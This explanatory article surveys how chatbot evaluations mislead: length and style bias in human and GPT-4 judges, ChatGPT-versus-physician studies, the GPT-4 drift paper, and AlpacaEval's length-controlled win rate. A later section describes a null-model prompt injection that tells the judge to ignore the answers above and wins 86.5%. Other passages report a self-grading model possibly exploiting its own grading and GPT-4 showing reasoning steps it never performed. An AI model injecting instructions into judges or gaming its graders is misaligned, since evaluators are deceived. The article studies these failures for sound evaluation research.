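The imitation models did follow instructions far better than plain LLaMA, much as InstructGPT had improved on GPT-3, and they produced less toxic text. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning might have worked better than the simple imitation they tried.

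### Factual errors against short answers and bad grammar

In these comparisons, the imitators' answers differed from ChatGPT's in many ways at once. In *Style Over Substance* (July 2023), Wu and Aji varied accuracy, length and grammar separately. They took 40 of Vicuna's questions, leaving out those that needed expertise or creative writing, and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer. Some were correct, some contained invented names or wrong numbers, and some gave seriously wrong advice. Others were accurate but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow instructions.

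Some of the errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The graders were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people the researchers call experts, and two language models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the questions' subjects. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, with these results for five of the twelve versions:

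| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Accurate but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answer with major errors 55 Elo points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons between the two. GPT-4 rated the short correct answer above the long one with major errors, but it rated the long answer with minor errors 110 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 65%. Both language models also preferred answers with major errors to answers with bad grammar.

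The experts did better. They rated answers with major errors well below short or ungrammatical ones, although they put answers with several minor errors level with short correct ones. The paper's summary, that judges favored answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones, therefore fits the crowdworkers and the language models much better than the experts. The expert ratings are rough because they rest on only 200 comparisons.

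Some of the preference for length came from the instructions, which listed level of detail among the criteria, so the researchers asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer at 1158 and the long one with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier order. Crowdworkers hardly improved when asked only about accuracy, rating short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

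Asking a judge separate questions can therefore recover information that an overall preference hides, but only if the judge can check the facts. The problem extended beyond 2023's models. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later and much larger comparison, found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

### ChatGPT against physicians

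Clinicians are much better placed than crowdworkers to judge a medical answer. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (JAMA Internal Medicine, April 2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. They put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Licensed health professionals, three per question, judged ChatGPT's answer against a physician's. The answers were unlabelled and in random order.

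The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of the 585 judgments. They rated the quality of information good or very good in 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

UC San Diego titled its press release *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. Other headlines included Neuroscience News' *ChatGPT Beats Doctors in Compassion and Quality of Advice to Patients* and, a year later, Hedrih's *ChatGPT gives better answers to health-related questions than human physicians, study finds* (2024). The paper itself concluded that chatbots might draft replies for physicians to edit. It also listed as a limitation that the evaluators did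 not assess ChatGPT's answers for accuracy or invented information, which is absent from all three headlines.

In one of the published examples, all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer even though the physician's scored higher for quality. Someone had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list inside a much longer and more sympathetic answer. On a five-point scale, the physician's answer scored 4.67 for quality and 2.33 for empathy, while ChatGPT's scored 4.33 and 4.67.

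In other cases the extra words were useful. When someone had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician said to flush it and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said to rinse for at least 15 minutes, explained how, and named the symptoms that needed immediate care.

The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper. JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, a clinician's review, objects that this "introduces clear bias" even with the labels removed, and that Reddit exchanges may not resemble ordinary messages between patients and physicians. The reviewer would have preferred to have patients judge answers to real patients' questions. Ayers and colleagues had already acknowledged the first two points, and that evaluators might have mistaken length for empathy.

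They also partly checked the effect of length. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time when it was among the longest quarter. ChatGPT's lead in log-odds, the scale used in the Bradley–Terry formula, fell by about three-fifths, from 1.30 over the whole sample to 0.49 for the longest quarter.

ChatGPT's lead was much smaller against physicians' longer answers, but that doesn't mean length caused three-fifths of the preference. Physicians who wrote more may also have thought more about the question. The check also leaves open what would happen at equal length, since the longest quarter of physicians' answers began at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's ran to 168 or more.

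Later researchers told the chatbots to be brief. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider, but they were studying whether people could tell the answers apart and would trust a chatbot, not which answer was better. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, come closer to a direct test. They gave 200 cancer questions from the same forum to three chatbots, with an instruction to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words. Six cancer and palliative-care physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5:

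| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

Claude's answers didn't keep to the length limit, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would compare at equal length. GPT-4's answers roughly kept to the limit and still scored highest on every measure, including accuracy, which the raters judged separately this time. This is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain the preference for chatbots.

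Both studies tested GPT-3.5, which allows a rough comparison. In the earlier study, where its answers were four times as long as the physicians', it led them by 0.87 points on quality and 1.50 on empathy. In this one it led by 0.25 and 0.74, and its lead on accuracy was not statistically significant. The questions, raters and model version all differed, so the smaller leads can't be attributed to brevity alone. Only the average length was matched, and physicians' answers varied far more in length than the chatbots', so many individual pairs were still unequal.

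*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and participants again rated the chatbot's answers higher for empathy and quality. They also rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the actual author. Coders found more validation, encouragement and praise for seeking help in the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot wasn't just adding words.

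On advice about medicines, though, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT. Their answers had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186, so longer answers evidently don't always get higher ratings. But the evaluators recognized nearly every chatbot answer as a machine's, so their opinion of chatbots may have influenced their ratings.

Newer studies tend to collect more than a single preference. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* had assessors rate answers to Reddit health questions in ten domains. Agreement that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met the standard exceeded 90% in nine of them. GPT-5 reached that level in seven, falling short on empathy, references and recognizing uncertainty. Other recent medical evaluations score a model's diagnoses against known answers, so a warm tone doesn't raise the score.

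### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Tests with known answers can also mislead if the way a model presents its answer affects the score. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

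Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had declined, and much of the press took the paper as confirmation. Business Insider wrote that the model "really is getting dumber", and Futurism described a "demonstrable worsening over time". The paper had encouraged this by reporting that performance on some tasks had become substantially worse. But Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

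Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied the same month with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pre-training, from its behavior, which later training can change quickly. A model may still be able to do something it no longer does in response to a particular prompt.

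The programming test is the clearer case. The researchers gave each model 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for "the code only", and sent the whole reply to the site's automatic judge. By June, GPT-4 had begun putting three quotation marks and the word "python" before its code and three more quotation marks after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but they caused errors in the judge, so correct programs failed.

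Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the paper had checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. That isn't quite right, because the judge also ran LeetCode's tests, but it ran them on replies that included the extra marks. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything that wasn't code and tested the programs again:

| Programs that passed | March | June |
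|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reply as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, reply as delivered | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's apparent collapse turned out to be a rise from 26 correct programs to 35. Some of that rise could be luck, since there were only 50 problems. GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to send only code, but these figures are no evidence that it had become worse at programming.

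The prime-number test had a different flaw. The researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime, and all of them were. A model could therefore have scored 100% by always saying yes, or zero by always saying no, without doing any arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The numbers were in the same range as the original ones and had no factor below 30 that would make them easy to spot. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite. A model that says "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, gets 97.6% of primes and 2.4% of composites right, so it averages 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. A model that says "prime" 2.4% of the time also averages 50%. On a test of primes alone, however, the first model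 scores 97.6% and the second scores 2.4%.

The March version wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases it did no real calculation. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try as divisors, did none of the divisions, and wrote that none of the primes worked. The June version skipped the steps and usually just answered no, and the average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task. Someone who judged by the visible reasoning would have rated the March version much higher.

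Their reply doesn't explain every decline. For the later version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had the models count happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June. A user who relied on that prompt would have seen a real loss of accuracy, though the figures don't show whether another prompt would have restored it. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam also fell, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on visual puzzles rose by about two points.

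Strict format requirements exaggerated other changes in both directions. One test required a yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the word inside the brackets. In another, GPT-4 worked within a program that looked up answers on Wikipedia. Its score rose about thirtyfold, from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form the program couldn't read.

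The researchers could see only the models' outputs, so they couldn't tell whether preference training had caused any of these changes. The cause made little difference to people who had built software on GPT-4, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted, a change in behavior can break a working product as thoroughly as a loss of ability. OpenAI let developers avoid this by staying on a fixed version of the model, but it kept each version available for only a few months.

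## 2024: An automatic leaderboard that favoured longer answers

Vicuna's developers had called their GPT-4 grades non-scientific, but this kind of grading soon became routine. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that Stanford researchers launched in 2023, used it to rank more than 120 chatbots. The researchers had wanted a fast way to compare versions of their own open chatbot, Alpaca. A run of AlpacaEval's later version cost less than $10 and took under three minutes, so anyone training an open model could afford to test it repeatedly. A high score was also good publicity.

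### One judge and 805 instructions

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, ranging from creative writing to mathematics. The model under test answers each one, and a judge compares its answer with that of a fixed baseline model. According to the official PyPI page for *alpaca_eval*, the leaderboard's software, AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced the first version on January 3, 2024. It used GPT-4 Turbo, which was then a recent version of GPT-4, as both the baseline and the judge.

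The judge replies with a single letter for the answer it prefers. AlpacaEval records the probability that the judge assigns to each letter, so a 70% probability for the model's answer counts as 0.7 of a win. The average over the 805 instructions is the model's win rate. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour the one shown first.

The developers had known since 2023 that length mattered. When one answer was noticeably longer, the first version's judge preferred it 68% of the time and crowdworkers 64%. The documentation, which also appears in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, compares several judges by how often they agreed with the majority of crowdworkers. A single crowdworker agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, while a rule that always picked the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time.

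The developers at first left the bias uncorrected because people seemed to share it. They later suspected that it came from how they had collected the human judgments. They also noticed that automatic judges gave more weight to style than to content. In one sample verdict, a version of the judge that explains its choices compared two answers about how US states got their names. It preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to an older GPT-4's, praising the bold headings and wider range of examples and calling the other answer "accurate but less comprehensive". The judge did not mention that the two answers gave different meanings for the name Alabama.

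Dubois and colleagues, who included some of AlpacaEval's developers, measured how far length alone could move a score. They gave several models the 805 instructions three times, once as they stood, once with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and once with a request for as much detail as possible:

| Model | Concise | No request | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
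| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50.0% in the middle column because it is compared with itself. Adding a sentence to the prompt lowered the same model's score to 22.9% when it asked for brevity and raised it to 64.3% when it asked for detail. Asking for detail also put Claude 2.1 well ahead of the June 2023 GPT-4, although the two were level without that request. Some of the difference may be deserved, since detail can be useful, but the request did not make Claude 2.1 a more capable model.

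### A model that graded itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University reported an experiment in which a model produced its own preference data. They argued that human judgments would eventually limit how good a chatbot could become, and they wanted a model that could improve both its answers and its judgment of them.

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters. In the first round, they trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, a separate model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It then graded each answer out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They paired the best and worst of the four answers and trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO. They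 used about 4,000 pairs in the second round and 6,900 in the third.

The grading instructions created conflicting incentives on length. They gave points for covering a substantial part of the question and for answering comprehensively, but mentioned conciseness and reserved the fifth point for answers with nothing extraneous. The researchers also used another language model, Claude 2, to compare answers from successive versions and help decide when to stop each stage of training. Language models therefore chose the training pairs, influenced which version the researchers kept, and produced the final AlpacaEval score.

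That score roughly doubled over the three rounds, while the answers became more than twice as long. The table shows these figures beside the model's percentage of correct answers on four tests with known answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge of science exam questions.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
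| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| MMLU | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| Natural Questions | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The MMLU score stayed level and the other three fell. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the training prompts were largely unrelated to these tests, and compared the pattern with InstructGPT's drops in benchmark scores. They also sorted the AlpacaEval instructions by subject and found gains in most categories but none in mathematics and logical reasoning. They concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

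According to the paper's abstract, the third-round model did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than many existing chatbots, including Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 0613. GPT-4 0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 15.76% at the time. The abstract's claim matched the leaderboard, but the Self-Rewarding model's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4 0613's, which averaged 1,140 characters, and about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. In Dubois and colleagues' test, GPT-4 0613 scored 23.2% when a sentence in the prompt asked for detail, which would have put it back ahead of the Self-Rewarding model.

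Yuan and colleagues reported the response length for each round and noted that it "may be a factor in relative performance". The limitations they listed included the known link between length and estimated quality, and the possibility that the model had learned to exploit its own grading. An early version of the abstract of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* called the work "only a preliminary study", but no version mentioned length.

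There was also evidence of a real improvement. The researchers judged answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the later rounds did progressively better against a model trained only by imitation. Their judgments agreed with GPT-4's, but the test was small, the judges had designed the method, and they too could have favoured longer answers. The model also became a slightly better grader. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three rounds. Most of its grading skill, though, came from the human-ranked examples in the first round, since a model without them reached only 65.1%.

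Press accounts differed mainly in what they said about answer length. TechTalks' *How language models can teach themselves to follow instructions* (2024) and The Decoder's *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback* both repeated the comparison with GPT-4. TechTalks warned in general terms that such a model might learn to earn reward for the wrong reasons, but did not mention that the answers had grown longer. The Decoder explained that GPT-4 favors longer answers, that the model's answers had become longer each round, and that a high score might not carry over to practical use. More excited accounts followed the paper's opening sentence, which was about "superhuman agents". De Gregorio (2024), in *Meta's Self-Rewarding Models, the Key to SuperHuman LLMs?*, called the method a breakthrough, and the subtitle of Weights & Biases' *Self-Rewarding LLM's*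 asked whether it was "The Solution to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

### Taking length out of the score

Users of AlpacaEval were already proposing corrections on GitHub and Twitter. On March 12, 2024, the leaderboard switched to a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues described in a paper the following month. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The method fits a logistic regression, the kind of model that OpenAI's researchers had used to adjust their summary comparisons in 2020, to the judge's preferences:

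P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. The three terms inside the logistic function add up to the log-odds that m's answer wins, and the function turns those log-odds into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. It is the same for every instruction and doesn't depend on length.

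The second term is the effect of length. It divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by s, the standard deviation of those differences, so a value of 1 means an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of two becomes 0.96, so the first extra paragraph counts for much more than the fifth. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, sets how strongly length affects the judge, and the term can't exceed φ however long the answers become.

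The third term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate this difficulty, γ_x, once from all the models together and then reuse it, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. The factor ψ_m − ψ_b sets how much the difficulty matters for the model in question. The term makes the other estimates more precise because it accounts for variation that would otherwise look like noise.

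To get the corrected score, the method sets the difference in length to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the second term vanishes:

Corrected win rate = average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Take two imaginary models, and leave out the instruction term for simplicity. The wordy model has a general advantage of −1.4, meaning that it is well behind the baseline, but on a typical instruction its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The terse model has an advantage of −0.8, and its typical answer is one standard deviation shorter. If φ is 0.8 for both, length adds 0.61 to the wordy model's log-odds on such an instruction and takes 0.61 from the terse model's:

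| | General advantage | Length term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy model | −1.4 | +0.61 | 31% | 20% |
| Terse model | −0.8 | −0.61 | 20% | 31% |

The correction reverses their order. It also keeps two properties that make a win rate easy to read. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and if A scores 30% against B, B scores 70% against A. Dividing each score by the length of the answers would break both properties.

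### Why length is a mediator

In statistics, a confounder is a third factor that influences both the thing being compared and the outcome. If some chatbots on a leaderboard had answered easy questions and others hard ones, difficulty would be a confounder, and adjusting for it would give a fairer estimate of the whole difference between the chatbots. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by giving every chatbot the same 805 instructions.

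The method used by Dubois and colleagues treats length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, although they sometimes call it a confounder. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's score. Adjusting for length therefore deliberately removes part of the model's effect on its score.

The raw win rate reflects the *total effect* of replacing the baseline's answer with the model's, including any change in length. The corrected win rate estimates the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of changing the model while holding length, the mediator, at a chosen value. If Y(a, l) is the judge's preference when model a writes an answer of length l, the total effect compares Y(m, l_m) with Y(b, l_b), where the model m and the baseline b each write at their own length. The controlled direct effect compares Y(m, l) with Y(b, l),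 where both write at the same length.

Both numbers can be right, because they measure different things. Someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes may care about the total effect, provided they prefer the same length of answer that the judge rewards. The direct effect is more useful for checking whether a new training method has made a model better at its tasks, but it isn't the same as capability. It still includes everything else the judge rewards, such as confident wording or bold headings, and it discounts a model for length that the user wanted.

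The regression recovers the direct effect only if no omitted variable affects both length and the verdict. For example, a model that knows a lot about volcanoes might write longer answers to questions about them and also be right more often. The regression may then attribute to length wins that came from knowledge. The instruction term helps only partly, because it is based on how hard each question is for the baseline.

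Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this weakness. They took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the bad answers were now also the short ones, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The researchers then added a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model's quality first. This reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

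### What the correction changed

The models that gained most were those with short answers, which were largely commercial ones. These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
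| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | up 9 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

The last two are open models whose names include the preference methods behind them. PairRM is a reward model, and KTO is a relative of DPO. Both scored above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, on the raw leaderboard, but were about ten points below it after the correction.

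Dubois and colleagues say that the biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. They think this fits their hypothesis that developers of open models had been tuning them to AlpacaEval and had exploited its bias toward longer answers. Rank is a noisy measure near the bottom of the table, where one weak model, Guanaco-13B, dropped 12 places after losing half a percentage point.

The correction also reduced how much a request for brevity or detail could change a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and after the correction they ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The improvement varied between models. The range for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7. The range for the June 2023 GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although its scores were now much higher, so the variation was smaller in proportion.

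The researchers also compared how AlpacaEval ranked 38 models with how Chatbot Arena, where people vote, ranked them. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after AlpacaEval was adjusted for length. With only 38 models, the rise might be partly due to chance. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

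A benchmark can also achieve a high rank correlation by placing strong models above weak ones, even if it can't reliably order the few close competitors at the top, where public interest usually centers. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, raised this objection when it introduced Arena-Hard, a rival automatic benchmark. Another benchmark, MT-Bench, had seemed to agree with the Arena 91.3% of the time, but agreement fell to 22.6% when LMSYS accounted for the uncertainty of the scores. The Arena was also an imperfect standard because its voters liked length and formatting too, and its operators later introduced their own correction.

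The Self-Rewarding model's corrected score does not appear in the leaderboard snapshots from that year. It is missing, for example, from a table of 41 models that the software company Klu saved in July 2024 and reproduces in *What is AlpacaEval?*. That table does include the three models it had beaten, with corrected win rates of 30.2% for the June 2023 GPT-4, 28.2% for Claude 2 and 24.4% for Gemini Pro. The Self-Rewarding model would have needed to gain about four points from the correction to pass even Gemini Pro. Its answers were longer than the baseline's, and every model in Dubois and colleagues' published table with longer answers than the baseline scored lower after the correction, so it would almost certainly have ranked below all three.

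Yuan and colleagues presented the paper at a major machine-learning conference in the summer of 2024, and the abstract still said that the model outperformed GPT-4 0613 on the leaderboard. That was still true of the raw win rate, but the leaderboard had used the length-corrected rate by default for months. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a later paper on the same approach in which the model also grades its own grading, reports that Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The starting figure matches that model's length-corrected score, so length can't explain the gain as simply as it could in 2024.

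### "GPT-4 level" at the same length

A length-corrected score can still support a misleading headline. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2024) described raising a 7-billion-parameter model "to GPT-4 level". Like the Self-Rewarding researchers, Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, but they used a separate reward model to choose the preferred answers. When training did not control length, the final model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and included meaningless repetition. Its win rate was 57.6% before length correction and 45.5% after.

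The researchers then added a penalty for length to the second and third rounds. The new model's answers averaged 2,045 characters, almost exactly the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, and won 50.5% of comparisons after correction. By AlpacaEval's measure, the small model was as good as GPT-4 Turbo, and its score did not come from writing longer answers.

Results on other tests did not support the "GPT-4 level" claim. The model's GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 65.8% after the training, and its MMLU score fell by two points. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult requests, rose from 13.0% to only 20.7%, against an older and weaker GPT-4 from March 2023. The training also brought some other gains, including a better score on a test of common misconceptions. But the "GPT-4 level" claim was based on one judge's responses to one set of fairly simple instructions. The researchers acknowledged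 that they had relied on GPT-4 as a substitute for human judgment.

### Moving the corrected score

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), another group at Meta and New York University found that the corrected score still depended on length. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to keep to a word limit. When they varied the limit, the model's corrected win rate moved between 23%, level with the original Llama 3 8B, and 29%, level with Mistral Medium, a commercial model. Part of this could be a real difference in quality, since a very tight limit forces a model to leave things out. Even so, a developer who tried several limits and reported the best result could have gained six points.

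The researchers argue that many requests have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. They therefore added a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. On the ordinary length-corrected leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo led by 55.0% to 34.4%. The length check is a simple word count, so writing style can't bias it, but the resulting ranking partly measures how well models obey word limits.

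The most extreme attack came in October 2024, when Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", programs that give the same reply to every instruction. A null model can't do any task, so it should score near zero on a reliable benchmark. The researchers first tried replies that contained self-praise or a request for a high rating, and these won less than 1% of the time.

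They then wrote a reply that imitated the form the judge has to fill in. It started with text that appeared to end the model's answer, followed by an order to ignore the answers above, a false instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. If the judge treated this text as the real form, it was comparing two identical answers to the false instruction, and it tended to choose the first. The researchers had labelled the empty answers so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. They also made the trick work when the software presented the two models' answers in the opposite order.

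This reply had a corrected win rate of 76.8%. The researchers then added a string of nonsense at the start, which they refined by trial and error on ten instructions from a public collection, none of them from AlpacaEval. The corrected win rate rose to 86.5%. The best result that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified was 57.5%, for GPT-4o. The same method scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

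The null model's raw win rate was lower, at 76.9%. The length correction compensated for its short reply by adding almost ten points. The regression can only adjust the judge's verdicts, which in this case had nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

This was a deliberate trick to fool the automatic judge, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce anything like it by accident. Anyone who read the reply would have spotted the trick at once, but AlpacaEval's maintainers had time to check only models in the top five and listed the rest based on what their developers submitted. Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could write replies that are much harder to detect.

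### AlpacaEval in 2026

The official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024. Its highest entry is still the null model, which is labelled as adversarial and has a score of 86.46%. Klu called the benchmark stale in October 2026 because the table includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The maintainers still make small updates to the software. In August 2025 they added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from a different judge are not comparable with the published ones.

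Researchers still use AlpacaEval in papers on training methods to compare versions of a small model cheaply. In June 2026 Wizwand, a website that tracks published results, showed AlpacaEval 2 entries from the previous few weeks, including a corrected win rate of 84.3% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies rarely quote AlpacaEval for new releases. LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0* lists only four models. The top one, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, scores 62.7%, about five points above GPT-4o's best score in 2024.

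## 2023 to 2026: Confident and cautious tones taken for accuracy

AlpacaEval could correct for length because software can count characters, but tone is harder to measure. A confident tone can make mistakes harder for the person checking the answer to notice. A cautious model that declines more questions will usually make fewer mistakes, and a company can present that as better accuracy even if the model has learned nothing new.

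### Errors that people miss in confident answers

In 2023, crowdworkers missed many factual errors in fluent chatbot answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes such errors harder to notice. They had five chatbots summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to tell the chatbots to sound authoritative, persuasive and knowledgeable in some answers and cautious and uncertain in others.

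Crowdworkers then looked for several kinds of error, including factual ones, which they were supposed to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves, to estimate the true error rates:

| Hidden instruction | Factual error, according to crowdworkers | Factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
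| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough, since they come from about 60 answers per instruction and from people who knew what the experiment was about. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which probably had the most.

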